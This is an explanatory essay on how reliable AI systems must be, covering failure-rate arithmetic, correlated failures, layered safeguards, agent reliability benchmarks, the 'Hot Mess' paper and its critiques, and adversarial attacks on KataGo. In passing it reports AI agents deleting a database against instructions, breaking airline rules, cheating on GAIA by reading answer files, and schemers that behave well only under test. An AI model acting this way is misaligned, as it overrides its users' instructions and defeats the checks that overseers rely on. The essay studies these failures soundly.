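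The second premise is about whether AI with ordinary failure rates would do more harm than good, not whether it would cause fewer than one severe failure a year. So the benefits count too, and they also grow with the number of actions. If each action brings a benefit worth $1, ten billion actions bring $10 billion a day. The 10,000 failures outweigh this only if they cost more than $1 million each on average. With ten times as many actions, both totals are ten times larger and the break-even cost is still $1 million. Scale alone therefore doesn't make AI harmful on balance. It would be harmful on balance only if the average severe failure cost far more than an ordinary action is worth, or if the failures did more harm together than they would separately.

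A stricter approach limits the frequency of disasters whatever the benefits. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, applies a standard tool of risk analysis called an F-N curve, which sets the highest acceptable frequency *F* for accidents that kill *N* people:

F × N^α ≤ k,

where *k* is a constant and α is at least 1. If α is 1, an accident that kills 1,000 people must be 1,000 times rarer than one that kills a single person. If α is 2, it must be a million times rarer. Yao assumes that the damage AI could do grows without limit as it becomes more capable, and concludes that the acceptable error rate falls toward zero. This follows from the assumption, but it gives no figure for any actual system.

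Yao also expects society to demand an error rate of one in a billion, and calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second would then fail catastrophically every 11.6 days. This follows only if every error is catastrophic. Most errors aren't, and if they were, an error rate of one in a billion would be much too high.

### Failures that nobody can undo

Some failures would end AI's benefits as well as causing harm. Human extinction is the clearest example, and a permanent loss of human control over AI might be another. For these failures, the important number is the chance of having none over a long period. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is (1 − annual risk)¹⁰⁰.

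| Annual risk | Chance of getting through a century |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% |

A 99% chance of getting through the century therefore requires an annual risk of about 1 in 10,000. The risk in the last row is close to the natural background risk. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about 1 in 10,000 per *century*, noting that humanity has already survived 2,000 centuries. Even the 99% standard would let AI add a risk about 100 times the natural one.

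If each of 3.65 trillion actions a year could cause an irreversible catastrophe, keeping the annual risk to 1 in 10,000 would require a failure rate of about 3 in 100 quadrillion per action, which no engineer could promise. But if only one action in a billion could have such an effect, there would be 3,650 dangerous actions a year, and each could have a failure rate of about 3 in 100 million for the same annual risk. Reducing the number of dangerous actions a billionfold lowers the annual risk as much as making each one a billion times more reliable, and it is probably much easier.

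### Copies that fail together

The formula gives an average, which doesn't show how failures are distributed. Suppose a million copies of a model are running, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each day. If their failures are independent, about one copy fails per day. The others keep working, and people can investigate the failure and repair the damage.

Now suppose the copies share all their faults and meet the same conditions, so whatever makes one fail makes them all fail. About once in 2,700 years, all million copies fail on the same day, and on every other day none do. The average is still one failed copy a day. If the harm from each failure simply adds up, the expected harm is also the same.

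But simultaneous failures often do more harm than the same number of separate ones. Other hospitals can take a hospital's patients when its system fails, but not if their own systems fail on the same day. If a simultaneous failure were also irreversible, the annual risk of irreversible failure would be about 1 in 2,700, several times higher than the 99% standard allows. The fleet would have a 96% chance of running for a century without a single failure, so its record would give little warning of this risk.

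Engineers call a fault that makes supposedly separate parts fail together a common-cause or common-mode failure. Real AI systems lie between the two extremes. Copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) but receive different inputs, so a fault triggered only by a rare input may affect one copy at a time. A bad update, or a change in the world that reaches every copy, can affect them all. The CrowdStrike outage was mostly of this kind. Copies can also pass errors to one another. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) warns that when AI agents use each other's outputs, later agents may accept an earlier agent's mistake as a premise, which produces correlated failures that are hard to trace.

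Identical copies do have one advantage, which is that once developers fix a fault, they can apply the fix to every copy, whereas each human driver has to learn separately not to text at the wheel.

### How reliable people are

An AI system can also be compared with the people it would replace. If it does the same work and causes less severe harm, switching to it does good, whatever its failure rate.

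Human reliability sets a high standard for AI. In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), the forum writer alyssavance started from the American road-death rate of about one per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one decision in 10 billion leads to a death. alyssavance similarly estimated one fatal error by an airline pilot per billion opportunities, and one accidental death per 20 million rounds of ammunition that Americans buy. McDonald's serves 70 million people a day, and by alyssavance's estimate its workers shout racial abuse at about one customer in 2.5 billion. By contrast, a good text-generating model of the time failed about three times in 100,000. alyssavance attributed this gap to benchmarks that measure average performance, when jobs such as driving depend on worst-case performance.

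The AI figure is now old, but the road-death rate has barely changed. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts it at 1.02 per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. (NHTSA is the US agency responsible for road safety.)

Many readers disputed the count of decisions. One, ArthurB, objected that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most wrong decisions with a later one. If only one decision in 1,000 is truly life-or-death, the rate of fatal errors per life-or-death decision rises from one in 10 billion to one in 10 million. Another reader recalled that pilots make an error about every six minutes but usually have time to notice and correct it.

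Others gave much of the credit to the surroundings. Engineers design roads and cars to tolerate mistakes. According to one commenter, drivers who tested joysticks in place of steering wheels steered more precisely but crashed more, because they could easily make an extreme movement by accident. A commenter called Bucky added that if people were bad at these tasks, the tasks wouldn't exist or would be less demanding.

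The critics are right that the figures describe people together with their roads, training and equipment. An AI driver would benefit from the same roads, so the AI itself doesn't need to be right 9,999,999,999 times out of 10 billion. But AI may benefit less than people do because, as another commenter noted, people have shaped everyday jobs around human mistakes, and AI makes different ones.

ArthurB and Douglas_Knight disagreed about which human drivers self-driving cars should be compared with. ArthurB wanted the cars to match a rested, attentive driver, since the average includes drunk drivers. Douglas_Knight replied that if robots replace all drivers, the average is what matters. Douglas_Knight is right for the second premise, because it concerns net harm, though passengers may reasonably ask for more. gwern pointed out that the gun figure leaves out suicides and homicides, and alyssavance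 answered that intentional murder resembles misalignment more than error. The human figures therefore can't be used as a standard for an AI's aims.

Measuring crashes per mile avoids the problem of counting decisions. Waymo, an American self-driving taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. The comparison excludes freeways. The company says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone, since even at the national death rate there would have been only about three over that distance.

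An independent study supports the general result. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.)

This is good evidence that AI can beat people at a dangerous job under limited conditions. It also shows that AI already acts where a failure can kill, with no supervisor in the car, as expected under the first premise. But the averages are weak evidence about shared faults. Human drivers killed roughly 90 people a day in the United States in early 2026, in separate crashes with many different causes. A national fleet running one software system could have a much better average and still be capable of causing, in a single day,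 a disaster that human drivers never could.

### Targets in industry and aviation

Many industries already set stricter limits for more dangerous failures. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in places such as chemical plants, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). It has one set of limits for systems that work continuously or often, and another for systems that plants rarely need, such as emergency shutdowns.

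| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous use) | Chance of failing when needed (occasional use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers choose a level by comparing the risk without protection to the risk they can tolerate. Suppose a chemical reactor would explode once in ten years without a shutdown system, and its owners can tolerate an explosion at most once in 50,000 years. The shutdown system must then cut the risk by a factor of 5,000. It may fail at most once in every 5,000 times the plant needs it, which puts it at SIL 3.

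According to guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the standard also bars engineers from claiming fewer than one dangerous failure per billion hours for any such system, however good they believe it to be. For an ordinary control system, built without these special methods, the limit is one per 100,000 hours.

In aviation, the most serious failures must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines as not expected during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type. An equivalent rule for AI would cover the combined operational life of every copy of a model. A million copies running continuously for a year would accumulate 8.8 billion hours, so even aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would allow about nine such failures a year.

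Aircraft makers can't rely on a low probability of failure alone. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) notes that the rules include a no-single-failure requirement, which forbids designs in which one fault could cause a catastrophe.

Researchers at Princeton University suggest a much looser figure for AI agents, which they think will probably need three to five nines to operate autonomously in critical domains. At ten billion actions a day, five nines would still mean 100,000 failures daily. But their figure covers failures of every kind, from an answer in the wrong format to a deleted database, and they recommend measuring severity separately. Whether five nines is enough depends on how many of the remaining failures are severe.

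### What safeguards can do

An AI system doesn't have to achieve twelve nines by itself if other safeguards stop most of its errors from doing harm. Suppose the AI in the opening example still makes one severe error per million actions. Limited permissions, such as a spending cap, stop 99% of those errors. An automatic check catches 99.9% of the rest, and a human reviewer catches 99% of what remains.

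| Safeguards in place | Severe failures per year |
|---|---|
| None | 3,650,000 |
| Limited permissions | 36,500 |
| Limited permissions and automatic check | 37 |
| Limited permissions, automatic check and human review | 0.4 |

The whole arrangement meets the target of fewer than one severe failure a year, even though the AI's failure rate is more than three million times too high to meet it alone. This is the best argument against the claim that the AI itself must be extraordinarily reliable.

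The figure for the reviewer is optimistic. HSE tells engineers to assume that a human operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. They may assume one in a hundred at best, and only where designers have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. With the one-in-ten figure, the last row rises to about four severe failures a year. Human review therefore adds one or two nines of reliability, perhaps fewer when a reviewer has to find a subtle mistake in a long report rather than respond to an alarm.

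The multiplication is also valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose one in 100 of the AI's severe errors comes from a fault that also defeats every safeguard, perhaps because the automatic check is a copy of the same model and the reviewer relies on the AI's summary. Those errors alone would cause 100 severe failures a day, and making the safeguards better at catching other errors wouldn't reduce that number.

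For this reason, HSE wants protective systems to use different technology and have separate power supplies and maintenance. A pressure-relief valve opens when the pressure is too high, whatever the plant's computers are doing. A spending limit that a bank enforces in conventional software could play a similar role for an AI agent, because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

Making an AI's actions reversible makes its failures less severe, but not less frequent. If an agent deletes a database that has a recent backup, the database's owner loses an afternoon restoring it. Ways to undo actions are especially important where no human checks the AI's work before it takes effect, according to Princeton University.

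How reliable an AI needs to be therefore depends on how much it does alone. The Princeton researchers distinguish augmentation, in which a person approves the output before it takes effect, from automation, in which the output is the final action. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The researchers note that AI coding assistants became widespread even though they make mistakes, because programmers review the code. For uses like this, the second premise is false, since AI that fails more often than ordinary software can still do more good than harm.

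### Where safeguards stop working

An AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second makes 60,000 in the minute a human reviewer spends on one. If it has to wait for approval, its users lose the speed, which may be the reason they wanted it. Otherwise, the reviewer can only find out afterwards what went wrong. Automatic checks can keep up, but the fastest and most flexible checker is likely to be another AI model, which may share the first one's faults.

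People can also review only so much work. Reviewing ten billion actions a day, at one minute each, would take about 21 million full-time reviewers. If only one action in 10,000 needed review, about 2,100 people could do it. But somebody would first have to identify the dangerous actions, and they might miss one that looks harmless in an unfamiliar situation. Developers can't simply flag more actions to be safe, either. HSE warns against alarms that arrive faster than operators can act on them, because people then miss the important ones.

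Backups and later corrections can't help with an irreversible failure. Trial and error has made roads and aircraft safer over many decades, but it can't help either, because there would be no second attempt. The first failure has to be prevented, either by making the system extremely reliable or by requiring human approval for actions that could cause one. Requiring approval is easy when these actions are rare and there is time to think. It is much harder in missile defence, where waiting for a person can be fatal.

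## How reliable current AI systems are

Developers usually test an AI agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and report its accuracy, the share of tasks it completes. Accuracy is close to what engineers mean by reliability, if the benchmark is treated as the operating conditions. But accuracy from a single run doesn't show whether the agent would complete the same tasks on another try, whether it can tell when it has failed, or how much damage its failures do. In 2025 a coding assistant made by Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Most benchmarks would count that deletion and a misnamed folder equally, as one failed task each.

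Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure what accuracy leaves out. They looked at safety standards in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries, and found four properties that those standards have in common:

- consistency: the system behaves the same way when it gets the same task again
- robustness: it copes with faults, changes of format and rewordings
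- predictability: its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded
- safety: its failures are rare and do limited harm

They use "reliability" for this whole profile rather than for a probability of success. They argue that the engineers' definition requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, none of which general-purpose agents have yet. They also left out deliberate attacks and the agent's aims, and they warn that an agent could do well on all their measures and still pursue a goal its users don't want.

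### Two agents with the same accuracy

Their main measure of consistency is based on repeated runs. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, then

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)².

A task adds 1 to the average if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times. The first succeeds every time on six tasks and fails every time on the other four. The second succeeds in three runs out of five on every task. Both are 60% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

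The first agent's users can find out which four tasks it can't do and give those to someone else. That doesn't work for the second agent, which may fail at any task on any day. If its chance of success is 60% on every run, it has only an 8% chance of succeeding five times in a row on a given task, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The second agent is therefore more useful if somebody can easily recognize a correct result.

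With five runs, a task can only score 1, 0.36 or 0.04 on this measure. An agent that tossed a coin on every task would average 0.2 rather than 0, because some sets of five tosses all land the same way. Consistent failure counts as much as consistent success, so an agent that improves from always failing to always succeeding gets the same score before and after. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way to separate consistency from accuracy, but the two are still partly linked. An agent with 99% accuracy can't score below 0.96, however its failures are distributed.

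### Fifteen models and two sets of tasks

The study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Companies have released stronger models since then.

Rabanser and colleagues tested each model on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, often over many steps. Each question has one correct answer, and people get more than 90% of them right. In tau-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative, talking to a simulated customer and changing or cancelling bookings according to the airline's rules. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark*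 page for this cleaned version, some of the discarded answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids cancelling.

Every agent attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. Results can still vary at this setting, partly because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. This can change a word, and one changed word can change what the agent does afterward.

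To measure robustness, the researchers ran three tests under changed conditions. In each, they divided the agent's new accuracy by its original accuracy, capping the result at 1. In the first test, calls to the agent's tools had a 20% chance of failing, for example by timing out. The second changed the format of data, such as dates and field names. In the third, the model GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.

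After each task, the agents rated their confidence in their work from 0 to 100. This gives three measures of predictability. Calibration is high if an agent succeeds in about 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score combines the two. If *c* is the confidence from 0 to 1 and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

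1 − the average of (c − y)².

An agent that is 90% confident and wrong loses 0.81 on that task, while one that is 90% confident and right loses only 0.01.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It isn't a probability, so a score of 0.87 doesn't mean an agent works 87% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still get a high score.

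### What the tests found

The most accurate agent on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, completed an average of 80% of tasks across the two benchmarks, or less than one nine. Many real tasks are easier than these, so the figure doesn't show how often agents fail in everyday use. But it is far below the three to five nines that the Princeton researchers think critical autonomous work needs.

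Princeton University also publishes a breakdown for each agent. The table compares the results in *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers the oldest model in the study, with those in *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Score on the 26 airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
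| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Apart from accuracy, compliance with rules and calibration improved the most. Claude 3 Haiku was very overconfident, and its discrimination score of 0.41 means that it tended to be more confident when it failed than when it succeeded. Consistency barely changed, partly because Claude 3 Haiku failed consistently. Similarly, its perfect score for robustness to rewording partly reflects how little accuracy it had to lose, since it completed only a fifth of its tasks.

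Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. On tau-bench, whether this holds depends on the measure. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the overall reliability score rose by only 0.19, while accuracy nearly quadrupled. But reliability improved almost as fast as accuracy when both are measured by their distance from a perfect score. The reliability score's distance from 1 shrank by 63%, from 0.30 to 0.11, and the share of failed tasks shrank by 74%.

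The conclusion is better supported on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall score of only 0.79 on GAIA. The tracker reports that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor.

In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend at that time had continued in a straight line, agents would have reached perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, and so on.

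### Consistency and rewording on GAIA

Agents' outcome consistency on GAIA ranges from 0.58 to 0.84, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60. A question scores 1 if an agent's results on it are all the same and either 0.36 or 0.04 if they are mixed, so GPT-5.5 got mixed results on between 42% and 63% of the questions. Even the most consistent agents got mixed results on about a fifth.

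Two agents on the page show a milder version of the contrast in the worked example. Their accuracies are similar, at 31% and 33%, but their consistency scores are 0.73 and 0.58. Two others each score 0.84 for consistency, but one answers 79% of the questions correctly and the other only 13%, so a buyer couldn't tell them apart by consistency alone.

An agent's use of resources, such as time and money, also varies between runs on the same question. GPT-5.5's score on this measure implies that its use typically varied by about half of the average. Across the 15 models, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a problem. Varied methods do no harm if all of them work, but they make it harder for an auditor to check what an agent did.

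Rewording the questions reduced accuracy more than technical faults did. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored 0.77 for robustness to rewording, meaning its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53% when the questions were reworded to look hastily typed. Other agents lost a third of their accuracy, and one lost none. In tau-bench, misreading a request often does less damage because the agent has only a few valid actions. On GAIA, it can lead to a different web search, and the error then affects every later step.

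Some of this drop may come from the rewordings themselves. GPT-4o wrote them and was meant to preserve the meaning exactly, but the only filter Rabanser and colleagues describe removed formatting errors and very short texts. In one published example, the original question requires the agent to work out which country the Eiffel Tower is in and what that country's capital is. The reworded version mentions France and Paris, which makes the question easier. Other rewordings may have made questions harder.

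The high scores for coping with faults show that agents can handle occasional errors, but not that they can work with tools that fail a fifth of the time. Most agents scored close to 1 at a nominal failure rate of 20%. In the published pseudocode, however, the program that injects the faults also retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. By that design, only about 2% of calls end in an error that the agent has to deal with.

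### Whether agents can tell when they have failed

An unreliable agent is much safer if it warns people when its work may be wrong. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot gave no such warning when it told a man he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the company to pay him damages.

Recent models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but they are not always better at identifying their failures. The most accurate agent on GAIA has a discrimination score of 0.57, only slightly better than guessing. Suppose an agent is right 79% of the time and gives a confidence of 79% for every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence scores which fifth of the answers to check.

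The Brier scores are also less impressive than they look. An agent that reported 50% confidence every time would score 0.75. Ten of the 15 agents scored lower than that on GAIA, so by this measure their users would have been better off ignoring the agents' reported confidence.

These figures come from asking the agent, which is often the only method ordinary users have. Researchers who can inspect a model's internals, or use a second model to judge the first, might get better warnings.

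### Broken rules

The safety assessment used GPT-4o to check the record of each run for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or opening an account without verifying the customer's identity. An agent can complete its task and still break a rule. For example, skipping the identity check does no harm if the caller is the account holder, but it could also let an impostor in.

GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of cases on tau-bench, compared with 64% for Claude 3 Haiku. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low or moderate in severity, though GPT-5.5's were slightly worse than moderate on average. Their scale counts a low-severity violation as 0.25, a moderate one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.

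A violation rate of 6% is a large improvement but still far too high for an agent that works alone. If it held in real use, an airline that handled 10,000 such requests a day would have 600 violations a day. The test also included only 130 conversations per agent (26 tasks with five runs each), far too few to reveal a disastrous failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

### How far to trust these numbers

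Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. For each benchmark they used a single scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. Another scaffold could have produced quite different results, and they plan to test widely used scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Running agents at a temperature of zero may make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgment, and GPT-4o is older than most of the models it judged. The researchers chose their measures before the experiments, but the choice is partly a matter of opinion.

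They also argue that tests like theirs could have given early warning of well-known failures, including Replit's deleted database. This is plausible, but they matched each failure to a measure afterwards and did not run the tests on the products that failed.

The study also had to be corrected, because the first version's formula for outcome consistency gave 0 to every task with mixed results. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. Four readers independently noticed the flaw. The early figures, which ranged from 30% to 75%, are still meaningful because they give the share of tasks on which all five runs ended the same way.

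The researchers also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. Agents could open a file containing the correct answers, folder names revealed which benchmark it was, and many agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The final version closes these gaps. Mistakes in tau-bench's answer keys had the opposite effect and made agents look worse, since an agent that correctly and confidently solved a task looked overconfident when the key was wrong. With error rates this high in the tests, benchmarks like the original tau-bench could not have confirmed even two nines (99%) of reliability.

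### Random errors and systematic ones

Copies of an agent are much less likely to fail together if the agent's errors are random than if they are systematic (the same every time). *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of AI models' error is random and how much is systematic. The research was part of a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

They used a standard result from statistics:

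error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how widely the answers spread around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, which is all bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so its error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

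They collected at least 30 answers to most questions from the models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would behave in situations relevant to safety, such as being disconnected. Because multiple-choice answers aren't numbers, they used an equivalent formula for those questions, based on the probability a model gives each option. Two other formulas gave similar results.

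The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. To test whether this was only because hard questions require more reasoning and produce more erratic answers, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning. The longer half was still clearly more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

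Unusually long reasoning is more likely a symptom of erratic behavior than its cause. Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for all but one model. If length itself were the cause, a larger budget should have made them more erratic. A model may reason for unusually long because it has gone off track or can't settle on an answer.

Larger Qwen3 models had less error from both bias and variance. The share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call that last trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they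 learned to reach it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents by misbehaving unpredictably than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

### Objections to the conclusion

This conclusion drew a lot of criticism. The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence is only the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of one in 1,000 and a bias of one in a million would count as extremely incoherent, even though it would hardly ever go wrong. According to the post, it's unclear why such incoherence should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue goals contrary to people's interests.

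The objection is correct, and it also answers a commenter on the post who wondered how models could be getting less coherent while managing longer and longer tasks. Suppose a new model cuts bias² from 0.30 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.06. Its total error falls from 0.40 to 0.08, so it can do longer tasks, and its answers vary less than before. But the share of error due to variance rises from 25% to 75%, so the new model is three times as incoherent by the definition of Hägele and colleagues.

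According to the same post, the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, which are models that hide their real goals. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that a schemer would show up as bias because it would consistently cause an outcome people don't want. That is true only if the tests include situations in which the schemer acts on its goal. A model that behaved perfectly in every test and schemed only afterwards would add nothing to the measured bias.

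Two further posts question what the measurements mean. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models being tested, so they can't show which explanation is right. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that "incoherence" combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

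Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks had a seriously mistaken objective, which is the most important limitation of their study. Science questions have correct answers, and the small networks learned from a program that always headed for the right point. If the objective is wrong, the researchers expect bias to dominate as models become more capable. The video recommendation system trained on clicks is an example, because it fails its viewers in the same way every time. The study is therefore good evidence that today's models often fail erratically on hard tasks with clear answers, but weak evidence about whether more capable models will have acceptable aims.

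### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

None of these tests used tasks designed to make the agent fail. Results can be very different when somebody looks for a weakness, as happened in the board game Go. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. In 2022 a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained another program solely to beat it. Amateurs can beat the team's program, but it eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

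The attacking program won mainly by letting KataGo surround a small group of the program's own stones with a ring, then slowly surrounding the ring. A human player would notice the danger, but KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned this tactic and used it to beat KataGo without computer help during the games. Other leading Go programs had the same weakness.

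KataGo's developers then added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair and two of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type. Some of the repaired programs resisted the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat every one of them in most games, usually with another version of the ring trick.

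Go should be one of the easiest places to make an AI system robust, because the rules are exact and never change, nobody disputes who won, and a program can easily play millions of practice games. Attackers trained to beat the Go program KataGo had one great advantage, because they could practise against it as often as they liked. The weakness they exploited hardly mattered in ordinary play, where it had gone largely unnoticed for years. KataGo was extremely reliable against normal opponents but insecure against these attackers, and more skill at normal Go did not fix that.

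This problem is harder for developers of language models because people can type anything. Current safeguards stop most casual attempts at misuse, but skilled and persistent attackers can get past them.

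## How errors accumulate, and what redundancy can correct

Even without an attacker, small errors add up when a task has many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, the agent has a 90% chance of completing 10 steps, a 37% chance of completing 100, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000.

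The error rate a long task allows is roughly the acceptable chance of failure divided by the number of steps. A 99% chance of completing a million steps therefore requires an error rate of about 1% divided by a million, or one error in 100 million steps.

Ordinary computers easily meet this standard. A payroll program may run billions of machine instructions, and the processor gets one wrong so rarely that programmers can usually ignore the possibility. An AI agent, by contrast, can choose a good plan and still make a mistake at step 700.

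The formula is too pessimistic for an agent that can recover from its mistakes. If the agent notices and repairs 99 of every 100 mistakes, it can average one mistake per million steps and still have a 99% chance of completing a million-step task. People finish long projects largely by catching and fixing their mistakes. We can only find out how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer by measuring it.

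### METR's time horizons

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds at a given rate. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

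METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 80%.

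In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A year later, METR estimated horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80% for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish has been doubling every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is presumably for a 50% success rate, METR's usual headline measure. If the ratio between the two horizons is similar to that of the earlier Claude models, the 80% horizon would be roughly 4 to 10 hours.

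According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work alone for two hours. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

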